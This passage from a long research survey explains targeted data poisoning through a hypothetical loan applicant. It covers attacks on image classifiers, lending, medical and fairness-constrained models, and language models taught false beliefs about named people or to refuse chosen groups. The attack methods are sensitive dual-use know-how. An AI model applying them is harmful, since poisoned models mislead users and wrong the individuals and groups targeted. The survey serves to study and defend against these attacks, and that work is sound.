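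The method made attacks on large datasets practical. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures, changing one picture in 2,000 led a newly trained network to mislabel the target in 80% of attempts. Preparing the poisoned dataset took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 days.

### Attacks that only remove records

An attacker can also cause a refusal by deleting true records. If Dana's sixth and seventh neighbours both defaulted, deleting two of the four good borrowers brings those two defaulters into the vote, and she loses by 3 to 2. Every remaining record is accurate, so checking them one by one finds nothing wrong.

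Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) tried this on several kinds of model in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*. Their simplest method deletes the records closest to the target that don't carry the label the attacker wants. A second method, which takes more computation, starts with random sets of records to delete, keeps the two most damaging sets, and mixes and varies them over many rounds. When the attacker knew the model, the second method typically worked 80% to 100% of the time. For instance, deleting 20 of 400 training pictures made a small neural network misread a chosen handwritten digit in every trial and barely changed its overall accuracy.

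Those 20 pictures were 5% of the data, far more than the 0.03% in Dana's example. Barash and colleagues allowed themselves to delete up to the square root of the number of records, which would be 100 for a lender with 10,000 borrowers. Against large image networks that they didn't know in detail, deleting the nearest records worked in only 14% to 25% of attempts. They also note that a developer who knows how many records there should be may notice that some are missing.

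*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) presents a method that a model's owner could use to look for a minimal set of training records whose removal would reverse one prediction. The method first estimates how far the prediction would move without each record. A lender could use the size of the set to see how few borrowers a decision depends on.

### Why some targets resist

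An attack's average success rate matters less to a person than its chance of working against them. In the 900 attacks on aeroplane pictures mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues used gradient matching at a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Success averaged 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks always worked and 17.44% mostly failed. An attacker who doesn't care which picture changes can pick an easy one, but someone with a grudge against Dana has to target her, however hard that is.

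Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict vulnerability without running an attack. Their first measure, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of predictions for the target that are correct during clean training. To calculate it, they trained 100 models, each from a different random start, and checked each model's prediction after each of 40 passes through the data, for a total of 4,000 predictions. A picture that the models get right almost from the start scores near 1, and one whose predicted label keeps changing scores lower.

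They then attacked the 50 most consistent and 50 least consistent pictures in each class, in 72,000 training runs. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time against the consistent pictures and 93.83% against the inconsistent ones. In a smaller test with ten pictures of each kind, it succeeded 72.5% of the time against the consistent pictures with 5% of the data poisoned, and 70% of the time against the inconsistent ones with only 0.1% poisoned.

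Some of this gap may come from pictures that needed no attack, since the clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted in 1,135 of the 9,000 picture-label pairs. But the gap also appeared in an experiment limited to pictures that every clean model had classified correctly by the end of training. In that experiment, the developer retrained only the last layer, and the bullseye polytope attack succeeded against 49.8% of the consistent pictures and 94.7% of the inconsistent ones.

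A model's confidence in a prediction may not show how easy that prediction is to attack. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of aeroplane pictures that the finished model classified with almost equal confidence, 99.85% and 99.99%. The attack succeeded 46.8% of the time against the first group and 90.5% against the second, whose predictions had been less consistent during training. Dana could likewise have a score well clear of the lender's limit and still be easy to attack, if slightly different training runs would often have refused her.

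The other two measures take the attacker's chosen label into account. The poisoning distance starts from a finished clean model with parameters θ_c and asks how large a single step would make it give the target the wrong label:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model with parameters θ_c − ηg labels x_t as y_p

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. A short distance means that the clean model is already close to one that makes the mistake the attacker wants. The minimum budget, τ, estimates how much poisoned data it would take to produce that altered model. Training settles where the gradients from all the records cancel out. At the altered model, the clean records' gradients push the model away, and a poisoned share below τ is too small to cancel them. The class averages for τ ranged from about 0.04% to 0.34% of the data. These figures apply only to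 the altered model that the single step produces, so an attacker who causes the same mistake with a different altered model might need less.

The two measures take only about a second and half a minute per picture, respectively. Xu and colleagues tested them by comparing the easiest and hardest wrong labels for each of the ten classes, and each measure ordered the two correctly for eight classes. A loan decision has only one wrong answer for Dana, so a lender would have little use for comparing wrong labels, but it could still use the measures to rank applicants.

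None of these measures is reliable enough to guarantee that a person is safe. Across 200 random aeroplane pictures, the correlation between consistency and attack success was −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for bullseye polytope. A lender doesn't know in advance whether Dana would repay, so it would have to use a weaker version of the consistency measure, which counts how often the models agree on their most frequent answer. The correlations for that version were −0.095 and −0.390, respectively.

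On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the pattern sometimes reversed. For one wrong label, gradient matching succeeded against 65.6% of the most consistent pictures and only 25% of the least consistent. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 pictures per class were too few for stable training. A lender with few borrowers who resemble Dana might have the same problem.

### What the attacker has to know

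Xu and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the data, the model and the training method to measure the strongest threat. Attacks succeed far less often when the attacker knows less. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues ran the same tests on several attacks, using CIFAR-10, in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). The bullseye polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network that turned pictures into features, and 8.5% of the time when the developer used a different one.

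Ordinary training practices also made the attacks less successful. Developers often crop and mirror their training pictures at random to add variety. Combined with a more common training procedure, this cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, and of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. The attacks also depended on the exact target picture. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored only that picture, feature collision worked 7% of the time.

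Attackers can recover some of this loss. Geiping and colleagues allowed for random crops when they made their poisoned pictures, and prepared them on three network designs at once. Their success rate against the design that had been most resistant rose from 8% to 35%. Aghakhani and colleagues made their poisoned pictures using several photographs of the same object, and succeeded against new photographs of it 49.56% of the time. A real attacker would need an attack that tolerates similar variation, because Dana's income and debts will have changed a little by the time she applies.

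Results on pictures probably overstate the danger to loan files in one respect. An attacker can invisibly change thousands of pixels in a picture, but a loan record may have twenty fields, some of them yes-or-no answers, which leaves much less room to hide a change.

In another respect, the image experiments may understate the risk. A person can spot a photo of a fish labelled as a dog, but can't tell from a borrower's income and postcode whether the loan was repaid. A false label in a loan file looks as plausible as a true one, so the attacker may not need clean-label methods. The attacker in Alparslan's study knew nothing about the model and still reversed most predictions in four of the five with one mislabelled row. That attacker did need to know the target's details. Dana's would be easy for the lender's staff to get and hard for a stranger.

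### How many label changes a linear classifier withstands

Logistic regression, the exception in Alparslan's test, is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how many labels an attacker must change before such a classifier could give one chosen case the label the attacker wants. Their attacker can't add records or alter features, and doesn't know how the developer trains the model.

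They define the robustness of a case, r, as the smallest number of labels that must be changed for some linear classifier to fit all the altered data and give the target the wanted label. They prove that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. They therefore calculate a range for r. For the lower end, they split the data into small parts, solve each exactly and add up the answers. For the upper end, they add enough copies of the target with the wanted label to outnumber the real records, train a classifier on everything, and count the real records it gets wrong.

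On 15 datasets, the average upper limit on the label changes needed to alter a decision ranged from about 1% of the labels, for handwritten digits, to 31%, for loan applications. Some individual decisions were much easier to change. Changing two labels among more than a thousand could make the model classify one handwritten 0 as a 4. The gap between the lower and upper limits is often too wide to show how many changes a decision would take. In census data with about 80,000 records, the average upper limit was 2,542 changes, but the lower limit was zero for at least half the cases. For 5% of cases, the lower limit was above 500, so altering those decisions would take more than 500 label changes.

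An r of 500 means that after 500 changes, some linear classifier could give the wanted answer, but the developer's training may produce a different classifier. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels identified in calculating their upper limit and retrained, the target got the wanted label in only about a third of the census cases, but in nearly all cases in a set of tweets.

The definition can also overstate how many changes an attacker needs. It requires a classifier that agrees with every label, but in real data even the best linear classifier gets many records wrong, and all of those count towards r. If the best classifier gets 1,000 of a lender's 10,000 borrowers wrong, Dana's r is at least 1,000, even if a handful of changes would get her refused. The high figure for loan applications may therefore partly reflect how badly a linear classifier fits them.

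An earlier study, *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023), reported the more alarming result that changing fewer than 2% of the training labels could always reverse a prediction. Its method uses the model's loss function, so it suits an attacker with inside knowledge. When Gupta and colleagues ran the method on their 15 datasets, it found a set of labels that would reverse the prediction for every case in only two datasets, and for just 19% of cases in the census data. A failed search doesn't show that a case is safe, since the method may have missed a small set of labels.

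## Poisoning models that decide on loans, medicine and jobs

Most single-case attacks have used pictures, and their errors, such as labelling an aeroplane as a ship, harm no one. Researchers have also poisoned models built on data about patients, borrowers and defendants. In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker changes the output for everyone or for a group, so someone like Dana would be harmed along with many others.

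### Drug doses and interest rates

Some models give a number instead of a yes or no, such as a dose or an interest rate. The simplest kind is linear regression, f(x) = w · x + b, which adds up a person's features x with weights w, as a linear classifier does, plus a constant b. Training chooses the weights and the constant that minimise the mean squared error,

(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)²

where y_i is the correct number for record i. Because of the square, a record that is ten times as far off as another counts a hundred times as much, so a few extreme records can pull the whole line towards them.

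In a 2018 paper, Jagielski and colleagues attacked such models by solving the two-level problem for regression. They looked for poisoned records that would maximise the retrained model's error on clean records. In regression the attacker can also set the label to any number within the normal range, and adjusting features and label together usually did the most damage. They tried poison rates from 4% to 20%.

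Their medical data came from patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause bleeding if the dose is too high and clots if it is too low. The model predicts a weekly dose from a patient's demographic details, genetic variants and other medicines. At a poison rate of 20%, the dose predicted by LASSO, a common form of regression, changed by at least 93% for three quarters of the patients, 139% for half and 359% for a tenth. (The paper's text calls some of these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles, so they are minimums.) At a poison rate of 8%, the predicted dose still changed by at least 75% for half the patients. For a patient on the median dose of 30 mg a week, an increase of 139% would mean about 72 mg.

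The attack behind these alarming numbers was indiscriminate. A hospital with 5,000 genuine records would have to take in 1,250 false ones for 20% of its data to be poisoned, and doctors would probably notice absurd doses for most of their patients. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same mathematics against chosen patients by counting only the error on those patients, but they didn't test this.

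The loan data, from the lending platform Lending Club, were harder to poison. The model predicts the interest rate on a loan, and a straight-line formula fitted the data badly even before the attack, so poisoned records added less error. House prices were easier to poison. With a different method, ridge regression, the attack multiplied the squared error by 60, so a typical error grew nearly eightfold. The attacker didn't need the real training data, since poisoned records prepared on a similar sample of patients did at least as much damage to the warfarin models. TRIM, a defence from the same paper, removed most of the harm by repeatedly setting aside the records that fitted the model worst.

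### Poisoning everyone who resembles the target

The attacker who copied a target's row into the data had to know every figure in it, but a subpopulation attack requires much less information. Jagielski and colleagues (2020) assume an attacker who can only add records and can't see the training data or the model's parameters, but who has a separate sample of similar people.

The attacker first chooses a rule that defines the group to harm. The rule can match listed features, such as education, race and gender. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model on the sample and use clustering to group people whom that model represents in similar ways. The attacker then takes group members' records from the sample, mislabels them, and inserts them into the training set. Jagielski and colleagues measure the resulting rise in the error rate for people who were not in the training data.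 They call the rise within the group target damage and the rise among everyone else collateral damage.

The researchers tested this attack on UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,843 people often used in fairness research, with a small neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the worst-hit cluster, target damage reached 66.7 percentage points. According to the paper's text, the attack used 48 poisoned records, but a table lists 48 as the size of the group, in which case the attacker would have added about 96. Choosing the target group by listed features instead of clustering worked less well. Accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added two poisoned records for every genuine one in the group. With one poisoned record for each genuine one, collateral damage averaged 1.4 points over the five worst-hit clusters.

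These figures are for the groups that suffered most, and the 66.7 points is for the worst hit of a hundred clusters. Dana's group might be harder to attack. Even so, an attacker might be able to write the poisoned records knowing only that she is a self-employed tiler with a certain income and postcode.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that no automatic defence can stop these attacks if the model judges each group only by that group's own records. Suppose the training data contain n records from k separate groups, and the model gives each group its most common label. The smallest group has at most n/k records, so adding at most n/k records with the opposite label is enough to tie or reverse its majority. Among the 200 borrowers who resemble Dana, 180 repaid and 20 defaulted, so an attacker would need 161 false defaults to make defaulters the majority. Twenty were enough in the original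 example only because that lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%.

Real models also learn from people outside the group, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. The proof does not account for human help, such as a developer measuring each group's accuracy on a carefully checked set of test cases. The developer would have to guess which groups an attacker might choose, though, and few lenders would think to check self-employed tilers.

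Larger models seem to be more exposed. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 such attacks on three datasets, this time by changing labels on existing records. When two thirds of a group's labels were reversed, damage to the targeted group was greater in the largest models than in the smallest, by 89% on UCI Adult, 45% on a collection of internet comments, and 22% on photographs of celebrities. A plausible reason is that a large model has enough capacity to learn a separate rule for an unusual group, while a small one has to apply the same rule to that group and to similar records outside it. For a group of 314 non-toxic comments relating to Buddhists, the attack reduced accuracy by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 in a larger one.

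The smallest groups were hard to poison, however. They lost only about 4 points on average in the comments and 9 in the photographs, because the models didn't extend the false labels to new members. This might protect someone whose profile is very rare, but it is less reassuring for a loan applicant. The comment and photograph models had to infer the group from words or pixels, while a loan file lists the group's defining features in separate columns. On UCI Adult, which also lists them, a group making up 3% of the training data lost up to 80 points. The clusters that Jagielski and colleagues damaged most were much smaller than that.

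### Making a model discriminate

An attacker can also try to make a model treat a group defined by race or gender worse. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, use a measure from US employment regulation, which is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets the good outcome divided by the share of the advantaged group that gets it. Under the "four-fifths rule", regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The paper's attack takes an existing record, flips its label, and changes its features step by step in whichever direction most lowers this ratio after retraining.

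The attack was tested on COMPAS data, which cover 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, and record whether each was arrested again within two years of release. It widened the gap between groups in a logistic regression model while reducing accuracy only modestly. An ordinary attack on accuracy had much less effect on the gap. Records poisoned for logistic regression also worked against support vector machines and naive Bayes, two other common kinds of classifier, but less well against decision trees and random forests. When the attacker had to use a substitute model, the results became erratic once the amount of poison passed about 20%, and accuracy fell enough for a developer to notice.

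Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, explain with naive Bayes how far such an attack could go in principle. This classifier gives each possible outcome y a score,

P(Y = y) × P(S = s | Y = y) × Π P(X_i = x_i | Y = y)

and picks the outcome with the higher score. Here s is the person's group, coded 0 or 1, and the x_i are all the other features. The attacker adds members of group 1 who always have outcome 1 and members of group 0 who always have outcome 0, in numbers that make the two outcomes equally common overall. The attacker also chooses their other features at random.

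As these records pile up, P(Y = y) becomes the same for both outcomes and the other features become equally common with either outcome, so neither affects the comparison any longer. Only the middle factor still differs. For someone in group 0, it approaches 1 for outcome 0 and 0 for outcome 1, so the model ends up deciding by group alone.

The proof allows unlimited poisoned records. Chan and Tong's practical version uses fewer. It trains a substitute model, finds real people whose predicted outcome doesn't match their group, and adds copies of their records, relabelled to match. They tested it with gender as the group on German credit data, drug-use data and COMPAS, against four kinds of model. For logistic regression on the credit data, the gap in error rates between men and women grew by 83 percentage points.

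That result required as many poisoned records as genuine ones, so half of the final training set was false. Accuracy fell by 23.5 points in that case, and by between 18 and 42 points in eleven of the twelve combinations of data and model. A lender would almost certainly notice a drop of that size, although the paper describes the attack as stealthy. The paper's lasting value is probably its use of naive Bayes to explain why adding records of people whose outcome always matches their group is so effective.

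### Fairness rules that an attacker can exploit

Developers sometimes guard against discrimination by requiring a model to make errors equally often in different groups. One such rule, equalised odds, compares people who have the same true outcome. In lending, for example, the model should wrongly refuse men and women at the same rate among borrowers who would repay, and wrongly approve them at the same rate among those who would default. The fairness gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates, and the developer keeps it below a limit δ on the training data.

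The fairness rule gives extra weight to records from small groups, which an attacker can exploit. For example, a model might wrongly refuse 10% of the 3,000 men and 10% of the 100 women who repaid their loans. The attacker adds 100 women who also repaid but whose files look like those of typical defaulters. An ordinary model can ignore these records because they are a small part of the data. Under the fairness rule, ignoring them would raise the error rate for women to 110 out of 200, or 55%, so the model must either learn from them or wrongly refuse many more men to close the gap.

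Chang, Nguyen and colleagues measured this with logistic regression in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020). In one version of their attack, the attacker can only choose which genuine cases to add, and can't invent records or change labels. Someone who decides which files go into a lender's training data could do that. The table gives the average fairness gap between Black and white defendants on new COMPAS cases when the attacker adds one record for every ten clean ones.

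| Limit on the gap in training | Gap without poison | Gap with poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The stricter the fairness constraint, the more the poisoned model discriminated, and all three constrained models were less fair than the unconstrained one. The strongest attack put most of its poisoned records in the smallest category, Black defendants with the rarer outcome. Unconstrained models in effect ignored these records, getting almost all of them wrong. Models held to a limit of 0.01 fitted about a fifth of them.

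The experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The attacker knew the clean training data, and Chang and colleagues had moved the cases that were hardest to classify out of that data and made them available for the attack. The attack aimed to reduce overall accuracy, and under the fairness rule white defendants, the majority, lost more accuracy than Black defendants. Fairness rules are still worth using, since without poison they cut the gap by half or more, but developers who use them should check small groups' records especially carefully.

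### Judging people by how they write

In a language model, the group feature can be a way of writing, such as a dialect. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two small Llama 3.2 models on ordinary questions and answers. They added 4 to 200 poisoned examples, each pairing a question in African American Vernacular English with an answer built on a racist stereotype. They then asked the models the same questions in that dialect and in standard American English, and used an automatic classifier to score how toxic the answers were.

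With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 ordinary ones, the score for the dialect rose from 0.6 to 23.8 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 5.3 to 35.1 in the 3-billion-parameter model. For standard English, the score rose to 11.5 in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger one. The poisoned models also complied with requests for racist text that the clean models refused, and used slurs that were not in the poisoned examples.

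The pattern across doses is erratic, though. With the same 200 examples among 15,000 ordinary ones, the smaller model's score for the dialect was 66.1, while the larger model's was only 2.4, lower than before poisoning. The paper concludes that larger models are more susceptible, but these scores are not enough to establish that. Abbas and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for stereotypes in the answers, and it found them even where the toxicity score was low. A screening model could therefore describe an applicant in a polite but demeaning way and pass a check for offensive language. The study didn't test applications of any kind, so whether the same poison would change a decision is unknown.

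### Screening job applicants

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) comes closer to a real decision. Its attack takes the refusals that developers train into chatbots for harmful requests and extends them to harmless requests about a chosen group. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-13B on 5,000 examples of CV screening, plus poisoned examples that taught it not to summarise the CVs of Stanford University graduates. The screening system asks the model to summarise each CV before judging it, so a candidate whose CV the model won't summarise is rejected, whatever the job.

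At a poison rate of 1%, the system rejected 27% of the Stanford CVs, compared with 2% of the same CVs when the researchers changed only the university's name. The rejection rate rose as they added more poison. An employer might attribute a few refusals to an overcautious chatbot.

The attack targets a group, but a group can be very small. If Dana were the only applicant from a little-known college, a model poisoned to refuse its graduates would refuse only her. The researchers didn't test a rare college name, and a model might not learn one as easily as "Stanford University".

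Other recent work on hiring concerns applicants who try to improve their own chances. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined CVs from working recruitment systems and found hidden text in some of them. More than 90% of these insertions contained only extra content, such as lists of skills, and no instructions. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested similar tricks, including hidden commands to the model. Both papers study prompt injection, which does not change the model itself. None of the three studies poisoned a model against one named applicant.

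### Adding data to help refused applicants

The same methods can work in an applicant's favour. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) proposes "protective optimization technologies", ways for people to counter a harmful system from outside when its owner won't fix it. In one example, a bank's credit model wrongly refuses people with little money in their accounts. Sympathisers take out carefully chosen loans and repay them, and the bank trains its next model on the results.

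Choosing the loans is again a two-level problem, but here the aim is to minimise the retrained model's errors on the refused group. The bank's current model must approve every loan on the list, because only approved loans can be repaid, and each application must fit a real person. Another term in the formula penalises changes to other people's decisions.

Kulynych and colleagues simulated this with 800 German loan records and a logistic regression model. Adding ten loans, or 1.25% of the original data, reduced wrongful refusals in the group by nine, or by seven when the bank also received unrelated loans before retraining. Wrongful refusals of other applicants didn't change on average.

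Unlike Dana's attacker, these borrowers add only true records, but their additions also led the model to approve more people in the group who would default. The number of these approvals rose sharply from the seventh added loan. Those defaults cost the bank money, and it might tighten its rules in response. Kulynych and colleagues note that a loan on bad terms can leave a poor borrower worse off than a refusal. The plan also requires knowing the bank's training data or having similar data.

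Offsetting false records with real loans also takes more records than the attack did. In the crude scorer from the first example, twenty false defaults raised Dana's estimated risk to 40 out of 220, or about 18%. Her friends would need to take out and repay 47 loans to bring it back under 15%.

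## Teaching a language model false beliefs about a named person

A chatbot answers a landlord's question about Dana Orlic from patterns in its training text, so an attacker can harm her without changing any loan records. The attacker has to get false sentences about her into that text, and the model has to retain them. Researchers often call what the model retains a belief. Most of them measure it by comparing two statements and say the model "believes" the one it gives the higher probability.

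### How a name picks up a claim

Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise

−Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

over the whole text collection. Suppose 21 documents contain the words "Dana Orlic went", and 11 of them continue with "bankrupt" while ten continue with "freelance". If the model gives "bankrupt" the probability p and "freelance" 1 − p, its loss on that word is −11 log p − 10 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 11/21, or about 52%. So training pushes the model towards the frequencies in its text, whether or not the sentences are true. The attacker doesn't need any trigger beyond her name.

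*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines whether training favours the truth when true and false statements are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, but smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and close to 50% when the two solutions were equally long.

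One other false rule left the correct solution slightly ahead, and findings about arithmetic may not apply to biography. Still, the results suggest that an attacker would do better to repeat one accusation against Dana than to invent many different ones, and that a model wouldn't favour true statements about her merely because they were true.

Training can attach a tone to a name in the same way. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on hostile answers to questions about one famous person, mixed with neutral answers to similar questions on other subjects. The questions included comparisons, requests for recommendations and topics only loosely connected to the person. In one sample, a question about a carmaker's factories led the model to criticise the company's owner. Hostile examples made up between 1% and 10% of the training data, usually 10%, which is far more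 than someone posting comments on the web could expect to contribute. Inspecting the data may not be enough to stop such an attack, since *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) planted a favourable sentiment that survived filters built to remove every reference to its target.

### Rare names and famous ones

There are so few genuine documents about Dana that an attacker can easily outnumber them. A false claim also has less to contradict, which seems to help the attacker. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, usually one at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news stories and textbook chapters. They then fine-tuned the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

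The claims ranged from absurd physics to a false report about a well-known golfer's career. When challenged, models often stopped asserting claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but they usually kept asserting plausible ones. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes failed on every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five about earlier events. A false claim that an unknown tiler went bankrupt would also be plausible, and the model would have learned nothing that contradicts it.

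*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) indirectly supports the same expectation. It links the stability of a model's beliefs to how likely it is that related claims appeared in the model's training data.

Other evidence suggests that a rare name could make a planted claim harder to draw out of a model. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks that make a model work a chosen word into its output, and found that they succeeded more often with words that are common on the web, such as "birds" (147 million occurrences), than with less common ones, such as "Michael Jackson" (6 million). The study didn't separate frequency from other differences between the words, and even its rarest examples were far more common than Dana's name. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models often recognise a fact when the statement starts with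 a common name and ends with a rare one, but do so less reliably when the order is reversed. A landlord's question about Dana would run in the harder direction, because it starts with the rare name.

None of these studies planted claims about an obscure private person, so it isn't clear whether a rare name would help or hinder an attacker overall.

### Repetition, variety and warnings

Slocum and colleagues also found that their varied documents were much better than paraphrases of a single description at making the model apply a claim in new situations. An attacker who posts the same sentence about Dana a thousand times may therefore teach the model to repeat it without affecting much else.

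Producing varied documents is easy with a language model, but getting them into a pretraining collection is harder. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, placing that many would take about 31 million attempted pages and a million actual comments, though an attacker might succeed with fewer documents.

Labelling a claim as false may not stop a model from learning it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that presented a false story, such as a famous singer winning an Olympic sprint, with repeated warnings that it was false. The models then answered a broad range of questions as if the story were true, even though they identified it as false when the same documents were in the prompt. This suggests that a newspaper article debunking a rumour about Dana could help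 teach a model the rumour.

This result may not carry over to pretraining. In a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a commenter asked whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory, given that language models train on a great deal of fiction. If models took every story literally, they would probably report the plots of novels as history much more often. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one story may have a different effect from pretraining on a few such documents among billions.

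### Preferences that fade after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues trained their models from scratch, which makes their experiment closer to a web attack. They used three pairs of companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring the first company, trained on 40 and kept 20 for testing. The test took an answer favouring the first company and the same answer with the names swapped, and compared their probabilities, so a model with no preference would score about 50%.

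Their poison rate is the share of all pretraining tokens that came from the planted answers. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models to follow instructions (instruction tuning) on unpoisoned data. This table shows by how many percentage points the poisoned models' preference for the favoured company exceeded that of a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
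|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the effect before tuning was stronger in larger models. Those models were also trained on more poisoned text, because Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter for each model. The smallest model's training data contained about 26,000 poisoned tokens, and the largest model's contained about 520,000. This fits the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned records can matter more than their share of the data.

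More poison brought diminishing returns, however. In the largest model, a hundred times as much added less than eight points. One likely reason is that the poison repeated the same 40 answers. If each question and answer took about 50 tokens, the largest model was trained on each pair about 260 times at the lowest poisoning rate and about 26,000 times at the highest.

At the highest rate, instruction tuning left the smallest model with about 40% of its shift and the largest with about 14%. Ordinary tuning can weaken a planted preference even when nobody knows it is there. The planted answers behind these figures looked like chat transcripts, which a filter could easily spot. In the largest model, less conspicuous formats survived tuning no better. Answers without chat labels raised its preference by 18.2 points before tuning, but left it 0.3 points below the clean model's afterwards. In the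 two smallest models, though, the unlabelled answers kept more of their effect after tuning than the chat transcripts did (9.0 points against 7.4, and 7.7 against 5.6).

These results don't establish that today's much larger models are safe. The trend isn't smooth, since the 709-million-parameter model retained less than the one nearly twice its size. There were only 60 test questions across the three pairs, so 2.6 points corresponds to one or two questions. The experiment also can't distinguish a preference that tuning erased from one that tuning made less likely to appear in this kind of test. All three pairs involve companies that have a great deal of genuine text about them on the web, so a claim about someone with almost none might fade more or less than these did.

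In a different setting, planted claims didn't fade. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on text that didn't mention the countries concerned. In one study, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

An earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), reported that planted beliefs can survive later training. The researchers pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. In their belief experiment, the poison favoured one side in 50 product comparisons and the wrong answer in 50 factual ones. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe conversations and applied DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers. The poisoned models still leaned consistently towards the planted answers. For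 example, one generated the false claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the effects of poisoning persist, while Graf and colleagues found that they faded considerably, and the amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. If Zhang and colleagues spread their poison evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, whereas the largest model in Graf and colleagues' newer study got 52 million for a single pair of companies. The two teams used different tuning data, which may have mattered. They also used different standards. Zhang and colleagues count any measurable effect after tuning as persistent, so a small remainder like the 2.6 points might qualify. Zhang and colleagues' often-quoted finding that 0.001% of the data is enough applies only to an attack that made models produce gibberish, and they tested beliefs only at 0.1%.

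### Beliefs that carry over to other questions

A landlord who asks a model about someone is unlikely to use the same wording as the attacker's poisoned text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how far planted answers carry over to other wording, tasks and languages. They continued pretraining finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 simple facts, such as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit. Some texts gave the right answer, "puck", and others a plausible wrong one, "ball". The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic writing.

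The models gave the planted answer to 5–9% of questions when 10% of the examples were false, 27–33% when 50% were false, and over 55% when 90% or more were false. The highest rate, about 64%, was in the largest model. The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, which doesn't match the detailed results. The share of unclear answers changed little, so the models were replacing right answers with wrong ones rather than becoming less certain.

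At an even split, the models still gave the planted answer less than half the time, probably because they had already learned the facts. A model that has learned nothing about Dana would lack that protection. But answers shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, which is another reason to doubt that rare subjects are always the easiest to poison.

The change often came suddenly. When all the examples were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, when the model had seen roughly 80 false examples per fact. Churina and colleagues traced the models' internal calculations and found that the false preferences formed mainly in the late layers, the last stages of processing before an answer. Copying a clean model's internal state into a poisoned one at the right layer restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases.

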